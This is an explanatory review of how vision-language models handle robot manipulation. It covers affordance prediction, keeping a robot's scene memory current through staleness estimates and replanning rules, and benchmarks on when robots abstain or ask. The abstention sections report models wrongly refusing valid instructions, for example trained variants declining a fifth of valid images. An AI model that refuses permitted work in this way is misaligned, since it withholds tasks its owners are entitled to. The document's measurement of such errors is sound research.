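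Some risky exceptions don't show up in the averages. One robot could lift only objects that it could get underneath, yet GPT-5 and Claude listed things lying on the floor as liftable. Another could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but the models suggested cutting a screwdriver and a paint pot. For a robot that handles glass, these errors matter more than the missed affordances.

### When the context changes the answer

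A VLM may describe the same object differently depending on the role its prompt assigns. In one example from *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026), a model described a dining table as a surface for meals when prompted as a neutral observer and as a "barrier" when prompted as a security professional. An earlier version of the paper treated low overlap between such answers as a measure of how strongly affordances depend on context, but the version of 9 September 2026 withdraws that interpretation. In the original data, 363 of one model's 3,213 usable responses were empty lists, and the analysis counted each comparison with an empty list as zero overlap.

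The new experiment used 48 images, four roles, two wordings of each prompt and two random seeds. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average distance between answers was 0.315 when the role changed, 0.300 when only the wording changed and 0.295 when only the seed changed. For an older model, LLaVA 13B, changing the role made less difference than changing either the wording or the seed. A tester who sees an answer change with the context should therefore first check how much it changes when they reword the question or ask it again.

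The context may still help if it includes the task. In a small trial by Jones and colleagues, adding a simple task description raised the average score by 0.03 to 0.1.

### Asking, detecting or training

The simplest option is to give a VLM the image and ask what the robot should do. It needs no extra training and works with any object, but the evidence for relying on it is poor. None of the eight models in the first study beat "pull" with an open prompt. Stating the task would probably help, though neither of Sattigeri's studies measured by how much. An open prompt seems suitable for suggesting actions, as long as something else checks them before the arm moves.

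A second option is to put a part detector in front of the VLM. The 68% to 95% accuracy with named parts is an upper limit for this design, because the prompt supplied the correct part every time. If a detector finds the right part 80% of the time and the VLM then chooses the right action 90% of the time (both numbers are invented), the combination succeeds about 72% of the time. GroundBench also suggests that the detector should pass on the part's name as well as its box. But if the name determines the action, a lookup table can replace the VLM. On the 19 test objects, such a table would score 100%, because the answer key was a table of part categories and actions. The VLM is more useful for choosing a part that suits the task, or for parts such as knobs, which the study left out because a single image doesn't show how they move. Some tasks have more than one suitable part, and the benchmark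 in *Affordance2Action* (2026) accepts several regions for one instruction.

The third option is to train a dedicated affordance model. *AFUN* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, June 2026) describes one that takes a colour image with depth and a task, then predicts the region to touch and the path the object should follow afterwards. The model connects a frozen VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, to SAM 3 and adds about 32 million trainable parameters. Across eight test sets, its predicted regions overlapped the correct ones by 69.3% on average. A simpler pipeline, in which the same VLM wrote a text query for SAM 3, reached 42.5%.

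That comparison favours AFUN because, unlike the simpler pipeline, it was trained on data from the four benchmarks that supplied the test sets. AFUN's contact points fell inside the correct region in 67% to 97% of cases, depending on the test set. The paper compares these points with other models' points, but comparing them with the centre of the image would show how much of that success came from where the objects were in the image. AFUN's predicted paths were the most accurate of those tested, yet on average they ended 14 to 44 centimetres from the correct end point. On a real arm, it succeeded every time at picking up a screwdriver and removing a pot lid, and 80% of the time at opening a drawer and a microwave. It struggled with spray bottles and car sun visors, which were unlike anything in its training data.

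Developers can also build affordance prediction into a VLA. *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict which object to use, where to touch it, and its 3D shape and position before producing a movement. Compared with π0, the VLA it builds on, the model's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher on the LIBERO simulation benchmark and 38.2 points higher on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version with altered scenes.

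A dedicated model is probably the best way to find the jug's handle, if the model was trained on similar objects. But it doesn't resolve the last two steps. AFUN predicts the same region whichever gripper the robot has, and relies on a separate grasp planner to find a workable grip. It also doesn't check whether the jug contains hot water. Wang and colleagues warn that AFUN is not a safety system and recommend collision checks, force limits and human supervision.

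## Keeping the robot's picture of the scene up to date

A jug that was empty when the robot looked may be full of hot water by the time the arm reaches it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that keep a memory between tasks, describes a robot's stored state as a claim about a world that the robot sees only in part and that changes on its own. The planner plans as if that claim were true, so the system has to keep checking and correcting the stored state.

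### How a correct record goes out of date

People cause many of the changes to a scene. Giberna and colleagues sort changes by timescale into motion the robot can watch, objects that move between its visits (minutes to days), and alterations to the building (days to years). The second group probably matters most in a home, where the robot rarely sees a jug move and only later finds it somewhere else.

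The robot's own actions also change the scene, and they can hide the result. Once the robot has put the jug in the cupboard and closed the door, no camera can confirm the jug's new location in the robot's record.

The system can also record an action as done when it has failed, as in SayCan's loop. If the jug slips out of the gripper on the way, the list may still show it in the cupboard.

Late messages cause a subtler error. Suppose the camera sees the jug on the counter at 10:00:00, the arm lifts it at 10:00:02, and the camera's report arrives at 10:00:04. A system that trusts whatever arrived last will put the jug back on the counter in its records while the gripper is holding it. Storing the time of observation separately from the time of arrival prevents this, because the program can then discard the older observation. Each fact needs its own stamp, since the robot may have seen the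 jug's position more recently than its contents (all values are invented):

```
{name: jug_1,
 location: {value: counter_1, observed: 10:41:12,
            received: 10:41:13, source: wrist_camera},
 contents: {value: empty, observed: 08:55:40,
            received: 08:55:41, source: owner}}
```

### How old is too old

With a time on each fact, the system can estimate how likely the fact is to be true still. If people move an object at a constant average rate, with an average time T between moves, then

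P(record still right after time t) = e^(−t/T)

Suppose someone moves the jug once every four hours on average (an invented rate). A two-hour-old record of its location is still right with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If a plan to clear the counter relies on five such records, and the objects move independently, the probability that all five are right is e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

Turning the formula round gives an age limit. If the robot needs a probability of at least q before it acts on a record, the record can be no older than

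t_max = −T × ln(q)

The value of q depends on what a mistake would cost. Looking again is worthwhile when the cost of a look is less than the chance of an error times the cost of that error, so the break-even point is q = 1 − (cost of looking / cost of being wrong). If a look takes 10 seconds and a wasted trip takes 50, q is 80%. Nobody can price a scald in seconds, so for that the designer has to choose a strict value directly. The numbers in this table are all invented:

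| Fact | Average time between changes | If the record is wrong | Required probability | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster on counter | 30 days | Wasted trip | 80% | 6.7 days |
| Jug on counter | 4 hours | Wasted trip | 80% | 54 minutes |
| Cupboard door closed | 2 hours | Arm hits the open door | 95% | 6 minutes |
| Jug empty | 4 hours | Hot water scalds someone | 99.9% | 14 seconds |

The jug's position and contents change equally often in this example, but the limit for the contents is more than 200 times shorter. With a limit of 14 seconds, the robot has to check the contents just before the arm lifts the jug.

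The formula is only a rough guide. Household objects move in bursts, around breakfast for example, so a record from 7 a.m. goes out of date faster than one from midnight. Objects also move together. If one person always clears all five at once, the chance that all five records are right is 61%, rather than the 8% for objects that move independently. The formula also leaves out errors in the original detection. If that detection had an 82% chance of being right, as in one of the earlier invented examples, the two-hour-old record has about a 50% chance of being right.

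### Is an old record better than none?

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested this in a simple simulated world, a grid of 64 squares where some squares are safe ice and others are deadly holes. A language model had to cross the grid with a memory that labelled every square as safe or dangerous. The researchers then changed a cluster of squares, which made about 14% of the labels wrong. They gave the model the complete, correct grid as text at every step, along with the old memory, a filtered memory or none. To make the filtered version, the model first compared the labels with the current grid in batches of ten and removed those that conflicted. The table shows how often the model stepped into a hole, over 250 attempts per cell:

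| Model | No memory | Old memory | Filtered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Outdated memory made every model less safe, even though the right answer was in the prompt. But the test understates the value of memory in general, because a model that can see the whole grid doesn't need memory. A robot can't see into a closed cupboard, so it has to remember what is there.

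The filter was also less reliable with images. When Sun and Zhang showed the grid as an image, the F1 score for finding outdated labels ranged from 0.887 for Qwen3.6-Plus to 0.067 for GLM-5.1, which had scored well on text. GLM-5.1 flagged "safe" labels about equally often whether the image showed ice or a hole, so it apparently wasn't using the image. A VLM should pass a test like this one before a robot relies on it to check the robot's memory.

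### Marking remembered objects as unconfirmed

A compromise is to keep old records but use them only as hints about where to look. *LookPlanGraph*, from December 2025, works like this:

1. The system copies the stored scene graph and marks every movable object as "unseen". Rooms and furniture stay as they are.
2. A language model reads the part of the graph around the robot and chooses an action, such as going to the kitchen or inspecting the counter.
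3. A program checks the action against the graph. It sends references to non-existent objects back to the model and repairs simple mistakes itself, for instance by opening a container before the robot reaches inside.
4. When the action is to inspect something, a VLM receives a camera image and a list of the objects previously seen there, with a warning that they may have gone. Its answer replaces the unseen entries for that spot.
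5. The loop repeats until the model declares the task done.

The researchers tested the method on 50 tasks in each of two simulators and moved objects in half of the tasks after building the graph. Among the planners that relied only on the stored graph, SayPlan Lite, a simplified version of SayPlan, did best.

| Planner | VirtualHome, Llama 3.2 | VirtualHome, GPT-4o | OmniGibson, Llama 3.2 | OmniGibson, GPT-4o |
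|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayPlan Lite | 39% | 48% | 27% | 40% |
| LookPlanGraph | 60% | 52% | 35% | 42% |
| LookPlanGraph with correct updates supplied | 92% | 86% | 74% | 71% |

With GPT-4o, looking again helped the robot complete only one or two more tasks out of 50. Errors in the VLM's descriptions may explain why, since success rose by 29 to 39 percentage points when the simulator supplied the correct objects instead (last row). The VLMs described a spot without any error in only 26% to 59% of cases, and they often undercounted, for example listing three apples when there were eight. Both models date from 2024.

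The hints themselves were useful. On a separate set of office tasks, removing the remembered positions lowered success from 62% to 51%.

In a real office, the system completed 12 of 15 tasks, but a person carried out the actions. The method assumes that actions never fail. It updates the graph once the program approves an action, before anything moves, so if the jug slipped from the gripper, the graph would still show the robot holding it.

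### Replanning only when a change matters

A robot that never replans will act on outdated facts, but replanning after every new observation wastes time. *ADM-Planner* (Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan, 2026) describes a rule for deciding when to replan. The system stores fixed facts, such as the map and the task rules, separately from changing ones. Each movable object has one current record with its type, position, status, confidence, time and source. A new sighting adds support for a position, weighted by the source's reliability, and older support decays.

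The system then compares C, the set of facts that have just changed, with D, the set of facts that the rest of the plan uses. It replans if the sets overlap, if a skill fails or if no plan is left. While the robot is on its way to pick up the jug, the system replans if the jug moves but not if someone switches on a toaster. The comparison misses changes to relevant facts that are not in D. For example, if someone slides the toaster in front of the jug and no step lists "nothing in the way" as a precondition, the plan continues.

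The main test was a simulated recycling task on a grid. From the easiest setting to the hardest, containers moved more often, false reports rose from 5% to 30%, and delays grew from two steps to four. Each cell gives the success rate over 100 runs:

| What the planner remembers | 6 containers, none move | 10 containers | 14 containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 17% | 11% |
| The starting map | 100% | 84% | 62% |
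| Every report | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| One current record per object (ADM) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| The true state | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Updating clearly helped, but keeping every report or only one record per object made little difference to success. Xiao and colleagues call the three-point gap in the last column inconclusive. But keeping one record per object cut the information passed to the planner by about 96%. A fixed rule, not a language model, chose the next container in these runs. In a physics simulation with 20 runs per method, the starting map alone gave 50% success and both updating methods gave 100%. None of these tests isolates the replanning rule, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

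A failed action is a weak trigger for replanning, because many changes to the scene never cause one. If a clean plate gets dirty again after the robot has left the room, every remaining action can succeed and the task will still be incomplete. *L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a household robot in the AI2-THOR simulator, on five types of task with 20 attempts each. The version that replanned only when an action failed completed between 0% and 55% of attempts, depending on the task. The version that also received spoken-style reports of changes from people completed 65% to 90%. Looking around would have narrowed the gap, but the first version made no effort to do so.

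People can also report what a camera may miss. In a demonstration with a real robot, the robot was about to pick up a mug to hold cereal when someone mentioned that the mug was not empty, so the robot took a bowl instead.

### Updating the map after the robot's own actions

When a robot moves an object itself, it can roughly predict how the scene should change. *Dynamic Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs for Long-term Language-Guided Mobile Manipulation* (2024) presents DovSG, which continuously updates local parts of the scene graph during long tasks, so the robot doesn't have to rescan the whole scene. Khronos, another system that Giberna and colleagues review, uses a fast process for immediate changes and a slower one for lasting changes.

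REALM, which Quartey describes in his thesis, also preserves the object's identity. Its map is a photorealistic 3D scene made of millions of small coloured blobs called Gaussians, and each movable object owns some of them. An update has three stages:

1. **Predict.** The system takes the object's final position from the plan and moves that object's Gaussians there. Everything else stays exactly where it was.
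2. **Reconcile.** It compares the predicted scene with images from after the action and fills in what the object used to hide.
3. **Commit.** It adjusts only the affected part of the map, checks the result and makes it the current version. It keeps the old versions.

The next instruction then gets a new object list and a new collision map, both built from the current version.

The system has to identify precisely which Gaussians belong to an object, because they move with it. In the test scene, a garden with a blue ball, an early rule assigned 724 Gaussians to the ball, including parts of the table and the ground. A stricter rule cut this to 254. The first instruction moved the ball from under the table to a spot beside a conifer, and the second referred to the same ball. The system found it under the same name, 1.9 centimetres from the predicted position and 3.7 metres from the original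 one.

That accuracy is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real garden, because the robot's movements were simulated, an image generator made the "after" pictures, and the system searched for the ball in views of a map where it had already placed the ball. The system also restores the predicted position after the reconcile stage, so even a real photograph of a dropped ball would not have corrected the map. Quartey acknowledges that a physical robot would need new observations to correct predictions when a grasp fails or an object slips.

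One safeguard is to update the robot's scene graph after an action only if a separate check confirms that the action succeeded. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system called Thea. After each manipulation, a vision-language model judges whether it succeeded from the current camera images and a description of success, without seeing the planner's own account.

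On 90 test moments from three robots, the VLM was right 93.3% of the time. In all six errors, it reported success when the action had failed (two cases) or was unfinished (four cases). Suppose, for illustration, that a grasp fails 20% of the time. Without a check, 20% of the resulting records would be wrong. With a check that misses 6.7% of failures, as the VLM did here, about 1.6% of the records that pass would be wrong. The 6.7% miss rate is a shaky estimate because it rests on two errors in 30 failures.

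A failed action can also reveal a fact worth storing, such as that a drawer is locked. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) includes tasks that test whether an agent remembers such facts, and others that test whether it goes to an object's latest location instead of an earlier one.

### When the robot looks and doesn't find the jug

An empty view is weak evidence if the robot could easily have missed the jug. Let p be the probability that the jug is still on the counter, and d the chance that the robot finds it if it is. Ignoring false alarms,

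P(still there | not found) = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

For the two-hour-old record, p is 61%. If the view is clear and d is 90%, a failed search lowers the probability to about 14%. If the toaster blocks most of the view and d is 30%, a failed search lowers it only to about 52%. Both values of d are invented. LookPlanGraph's update doesn't account for this difference, because the VLM's answer replaces the old entries however much of the counter was visible.

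Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, measured how often a real four-legged Spot robot missed objects when using a VLM with a strict rule for accepting a match. The system never reported an absent object in 193 images, but it missed the target in 21 of the 63 images where a person could see it. The miss rate depended heavily on the object. The system found an orange cone every time but found a blue office chair in only 5 of 15 images.

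Looking again from the same place hardly helped. When the robot returned to eight viewpoints six times each, consecutive looks gave the same result 90% of the time. From three of those viewpoints, it missed the chair all six times, and it also recorded six misses after the chair was removed, so counting misses could not distinguish the two situations. When the rule required clearly different viewpoints, the robot correctly gave up on all 48 removed objects but also wrongly gave up on 18 of 48 that were still there. In all 18 cases, the object was the blue chair.

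The age-limit calculation above assumed that a look gives the right answer. For an object like this chair, another look takes time and changes nothing, so the robot should search elsewhere or ask. Shrote and colleagues propose that the robot stop using the record as a destination, without deleting it or declaring the object gone. If the robot later sees the object, it can use the record as a destination again. In three trials with a stool that the researchers had removed, a robot that forgot its earlier failed search chose the old location every time, while a robot using the new method never did. The trials ended when the robot chose a destination, so they don't show whether the new method would have helped it find anything sooner.

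### One jug that moved, or two

If the robot finds a jug on the dining table and has a record of one on the counter, it has to decide whether they are the same jug. ADM-Planner compares the sighting with the nearest record of the same type and treats them as one object if they are within a set distance. With a hypothetical limit of half a metre, a jug pushed 30 centimetres along the counter keeps its name. A jug carried to the dining table is recorded as jug_2, and jug_1 stays on the counter in the records until its support decays or the robot confirms that the spot is empty. The planner can also mistake two jugs for one if someone puts the first away and leaves a different one nearby.

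When a robot sees a jug on the table after recording one elsewhere, checking the old location can help it tell whether the two are the same. If a jug is still there, the house has two. If the spot is clearly empty, the jug probably moved, but it could also be in the dishwasher while a second jug stands on the table. Whether it is the same jug doesn't matter for an instruction like "clear the counter". If the owner wants a particular jug, the robot needs to recognize a distinguishing feature, such as a chip in the rim, or ask the owner.

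### When the new information is wrong

Suppose the robot put the jug in the cupboard five minutes ago and checked that it was there. The detector from the earlier example, which finds 90% of real jugs and has a 5% false alarm rate, now reports a jug on the counter. If someone moves the jug every four hours on average, there is about a 2% chance that it has been moved since the check. Even if a moved jug always ended up on the counter, the report would have only about a 27% chance of being right, and the "jug" is more likely to be the vase. If the robot had last checked the cupboard two hours ago, the same report would have a 92% chance of being right. (All these rates are invented.) A robot that always accepted the newest observation would treat both cases the same.

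ADM-Planner protects recent successes with a simpler rule, under which a new sighting can change an object's recorded position but cannot overturn the record of a grasp or delivery that the robot has verified. This works for recycling, where cans stay where the robot puts them. In a kitchen, the owner may take the jug out again ten minutes later, so the protection should expire there.

Misinterpreting a report of a change can do as much damage as a false detection. In a text-only household simulation, Agarwal and colleagues found that a robot that never updated its graph of the scene still produced correct plans for 67.5% of tasks, because most changes didn't affect the task at hand. When GPT-4o updated the graph from written reports without further help, it got 71.5% of the updates right, but correct plans rose only to 72.5%. Showing the model just the relevant part of the graph and checking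 its edits against formal rules raised correct updates to 98% and correct plans to 90%. In one failure without these aids, GPT-4o was told that someone had switched off the laundry room light. It deleted the fact that the light was in the laundry room and left the light recorded as on.

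## Making the robot stop or ask when the instruction does not fit the scene

HEAL's planners wrote absent objects into their goals, and in LIBERO-PRO an arm reached for a bottle that the researchers had removed. The better response in both cases would have been abstention, which means withholding action and saying why, or asking, when an instruction does not fit the scene. The right form of abstention depends on what is wrong:

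| Mismatch | Jug example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | There is no jug on the counter | Search, then report where the robot looked |
| Several possible referents | Two glass jugs stand on the counter | Ask which one |
| Impossible action | The jug is too tall for the shelf, even tilted | Say so and suggest another place |
| False belief about the current state | The jug is already in the cupboard | Say so and leave it there |

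### How often planners abstain

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboAbstention, a benchmark of 1,250 images and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the objects in each image and proposed some that were absent. Fixed rules then picked out mismatches, and templates turned them into instructions, such as "pick up the red bowl" for an image with two red bowls. Besides the four mismatches above, the benchmark covers vague wording, personal preferences, contradictory requests and requests that need a sense the robot lacks, such as smell.

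The table shows how often each model abstained. The "impossible action" column rests on only 50 instructions.

| Model | Missing referent | Several referents | Impossible action | False belief | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 6.0% | 26.0% | 28.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 3.8% | 8.0% | 15.5% | 18.8% |
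| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview | 31.7% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 7.6% | 9.2% |

All six models did worst when several objects matched the instruction. GPT-5.4 didn't abstain on any of these 420 instructions, and its most common failure across the benchmark was to pick one plausible target and carry on. That is fine if any of the matching objects would do, but not if the owner wants a particular one.

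The missing-referent scores may overstate how well a household robot would perform. The benchmark tends to use absent objects that would be surprising in the scene, such as a rubber duck on a workbench. A jug missing from a kitchen is harder to detect, because kitchens usually have one and a model may respond as if it were there.

More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning off and on 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may lead a model to invent workarounds.

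### What a prompt can fix

The default prompt asked each model to describe what it would do to complete the task and did not mention refusing. The researchers then tried a prompt that listed the situations that call for abstention, with an example of each. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, this raised Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview from 18.2% to 93.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%. The models could evidently recognise many of the mismatches when the prompt gave them the option to abstain. But the prompt listed the same eight categories that the benchmark tests, so the result is little evidence of how the models would handle other kinds of mismatch.

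A more serious gap, which PAC Bench's constraint questions share, is that every test instruction calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. One example in the improved prompt shows a task the robot should carry out, but the study didn't test whether the models still carried out such tasks.

Suppose that 5% of an owner's instructions don't fit the scene, and that a robot abstains on 93.6% of those but also on 10% of valid instructions. (The 5% and 10% are invented.) Out of 1,000 instructions, it would abstain correctly on about 47 and wrongly on 95, so about two-thirds of its abstentions would be mistakes.

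*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that two of its trained variants wrongly declined a fifth of valid images, while another declined almost none. It also found that training a model to reject false questions about valid images didn't teach it to decline valid questions about invalid images. Engineers should therefore test each kind of mismatch separately, and include valid instructions to catch false refusals.

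Another weakness in the scoring is that a model's score could depend on how it worded a proposal to search. A language model judged whether each answer counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time. Its instructions treated "I would first scan the area to locate it" as abstention, yet the analysis of GPT-5.4's failures includes 287 cases of searching and then acting.

### Failing a task is not refusing it

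A vision-language-action (VLA) model usually outputs only movements, so it can't refuse an instruction in words. If someone tells it to put a jug in the cupboard and there is no jug, the arm may stay still, or it may grab a vase and drop it. A success rate counts both outcomes as failures.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) separated the two by comparing movements. It altered instructions from the LIBERO simulation benchmark so that they contradicted themselves, named something absent, assumed a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. This produced 1,413 conflict cases with two prompts each, for a total of 2,826 tasks. Every conflict run was paired with a run of the same VLA on the valid task, from the same starting state. To study failures, the paper kept only the pairs in which the VLA completed the valid task, which ruled out tasks the VLA could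 never do.

Three measures compare the runs in each pair:

- **Target approach** divides how much closer the gripper got to the original object in the conflict run by how much closer it got in the valid run, with a maximum of 1. If the gripper moved 40 centimetres closer to the jug in the valid run and 30 in the conflict run (invented distances), the score is 0.75.
- **Path similarity** is e^(−d / 10 cm), where d is the average distance between matched points on the two paths. Identical paths score 1, and paths 10 centimetres apart score 0.37.
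- **Action suppression** is the proportional drop in the size of the movement commands. An arm that stopped completely would score 1.

The table shows four of the eight VLAs. The last three columns cover only conflict runs that failed when the matching valid run succeeded. "Early" means the first 20 actions.

| Model | Valid task completed | Original goal completed despite conflict | Target approach | Early path similarity | Action suppression |
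|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 0.687 | 0.761 | 0.370 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 0.741 | 0.845 | 0.178 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 0.677 | 0.750 | 0.199 |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 0.586 | 0.653 | 0.192 |

In OpenVLA's failed runs, the gripper still covered 69% of the usual approach to the object on average, even though the model looks the most cautious if one counts only completed goals. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "Failed Persistence", but they note that the failed runs varied widely, so the label doesn't fit all of them.

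Early path similarity stayed above 0.650 for all eight models, which corresponds to paths about 4 centimetres apart. This is weak evidence on its own, because both runs start from the same position and the arm may not move far in 20 actions. If the arm moved 8 centimetres in a straight line during the valid run (a hypothetical distance), an arm that never moved would still score about 0.67 or more. The other two measures rule out a motionless arm, which would score 0 for target approach and 1 for action suppression.

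A robot can sometimes reasonably carry on when the instruction doesn't fit the scene. If the owner asks for the jug to the left of the toaster and the only jug is on the right, most people would pick it up. Completing the original goal is harder to defend when the instruction names something that isn't there, yet the eight models still completed it in an average of 64.3% of those runs.

Telling the models to check the premises first had mixed effects. Target approach fell in only four of the eight models, and no model improved on every movement measure. For π0-FAST, the prompt cut completion of the original goal under conflict by 20.8 percentage points, but it also cut success on valid tasks by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these two models generally rather than making them more selective. A prompt that works for a text planner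 may therefore do nothing useful for a VLA, and a separate program that can block the arm looks like the safer design.

### Searching before reporting that something is missing

A robot can't tell from one image that a kitchen has no jug, only that there isn't one on the visible part of the counter. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated agents can establish by searching that an object is absent. The paper also cites a memory experiment in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven trials, so owners will probably send robots to the wrong place fairly often.

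The benchmark uses scans of real buildings. Each original instruction sends the agent to an object in a particular room. A language model paired each instruction with an impossible version by swapping the object for a plausible one that the room didn't contain, and a detector checked every view of the room for the new object. A manual audit of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%. The agent has to reach the room, look around and end with "found" or "not found". The main test has 718 pairs in buildings that the agents had not seen in training.

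Adding a "not found" action to an existing agent is easy, but the agent may then use it too early. Su and colleagues attribute this to training by imitation, because many search paths are reasonable and nothing in the examples marks the point at which a search is complete. Their score therefore rewards searching as well as the right answer:

score = room reached × correct decision × share of the room's objects seen × length factor

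The first two terms are 0 or 1. The length factor compares the agent's search with a reference search, and falls if the agent's is either shorter or longer. Suppose the reference is 10 metres long. An agent that walks 5 metres, sees 60% of the objects and answers correctly scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. One that walks 10 metres and sees 90% scores 0.90. (These numbers are invented.)

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Average score |
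|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, trained navigator | 53.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, choosing from marked images | 39.4% | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 5.6% |

ROAM, the researchers' own system, uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it. With GPT-4o, it decided correctly in about 66% of the attempts where it reached the room (41.4 / 62.6). Always answering "not found" would have been right about 50% of the time, since half the instructions named an absent object. The language models are old, and newer ones would probably search better.

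When ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly reported that an object was missing, it had failed to reach the right room in 55.7% of cases. Errors in recognising the object caused another 31.0%, and poor searching caused the rest. A household robot that goes to the wrong room might search the dining room and then tell its owner that the kitchen has no jug. A report such as "no jug on the kitchen counter or table" would let the owner spot this mistake. ROAM also depends on a fixed detection threshold, which may not suit a different kind of building.

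### Confidence thresholds and questions

A robot can also abstain when its confidence is too low, but someone has to choose the threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that derives the threshold from data. A language model writes up to four possible next steps, a program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each option a probability. KnowNo drops the options below the threshold. The robot acts if one option remains and asks if several do.

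The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. In an invented example, an engineer collects 99 situations with known answers and wants the set to contain the right option 85% of the time:

1. For each situation, the engineer calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. The engineer sorts the 99 results and takes the 85th smallest, because 0.85 × (99 + 1) = 85. Suppose it is 0.72.
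3. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

If the model gives 0.46 to the left jug, 0.38 to the right jug and 0.09 to the vase, both jugs remain candidates and the robot asks. If it gives 0.81 to one jug, the robot acts.

In a real office kitchen, KnowNo handled deliberately ambiguous requests with a target of planning correctly 85% of the time. It chose the right plan 87% of the time, completed 76% of the tasks, and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, the robot planned correctly 62% of the time. In a separate test of planning alone, GPT-3.5 also met the target but had to ask in 86% of cases, so using a less suitable model led to more questions rather than more errors.

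Like the precondition check, this guarantee depends on the scene description. Ren and colleagues state that it assumes the text describes the objects correctly. It also requires new situations to resemble the calibration data and people to answer the robot's questions correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) singles out the assumption that people answer correctly as a weakness.

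A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for calibration. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested six open VLMs on diagnosing why a simulated arm had failed. When the arm had dropped an object, one model's stated confidence was always 50 and another's was always 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". Moving that option from last to first in the list cut how often models chose it from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way. The models had only 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

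A planner can also look up the facts before deciding whether to ask. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this with SG-CoT, the planner that fetches parts of a scene graph by calling functions. If a search for red bowls returns two, the planner checks what is in each and asks about the difference. If the search returns none, the planner reports that and asks for an alternative.

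The SG-CoT paper reports 400 simulated tabletop trials, with 100 each for duplicate targets, missing targets, vague instructions and clear instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, SG-CoT asked a question in 96% of trials with a missing target and 99% of those with a vague instruction, but in only 77% of those with duplicates. It completed 86% of the missing-target trials, 98% of the vague-instruction trials and 51% of the duplicate-target trials. Replacing the graph lookups with the whole graph pasted into the prompt cut the overall detection score from 80% to 48%.

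Results for the clear instructions aren't reported separately. If the overall detection score of 80% is an average over all 400 trials, the score for clear instructions would be only about 48%, which would mean the planner often asked needlessly or acted wrongly when nothing was ambiguous. But the same calculation gives a success rate of about 77% for those trials, which is hard to reconcile with 48%, so the estimate mainly shows that the separate results are needed.

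### Choosing between acting, looking again and asking

Looking again helps only if the missing fact is visible somewhere. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) makes this distinction: a new view can reveal a hidden label, but only the user can supply an unstated preference. The robot also has to weigh the cost of each choice. Let W be the cost of handling the wrong object, L the cost of a look and Q the cost of a question. If p is the probability that the robot's current choice is right, and p_L and p_Q are the probabilities after a look and after an answer, the expected costs are

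- acting now: W × (1 − p)
- looking first: L + W × (1 − p_L)
- asking first: Q + W × (1 − p_Q)

Suppose that a robot loses 100 points for choosing the wrong object, 5 for looking from a new angle and 15 for asking a question. It identifies the jug correctly 90% of the time after a new look and 98% of the time after an answer. All these numbers are invented.

| Situation | p | Act now | Look first | Ask first |
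|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two glass objects, one of which is the jug | 70% | 30 | **15** | 17 |
| Two jugs, and the owner wants one of them | 50% | 50 | 55 | **17** |
| One jug in clear view | 97% | **3** | 8 | 17 |

In the middle row, looking adds a 5-point penalty and leaves the robot just as unsure, because no camera angle shows which jug the owner meant. In the top row, looking is the best option only because the new angle is informative. If it identified the jug just 75% of the time, the penalty for looking would be 30 points, no better than acting at once, and the robot should ask. In the bottom row, looking isn't reliable enough to change the robot's choice, so it only adds to the penalty.

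Asking beats acting whenever

p < p_Q − Q / W

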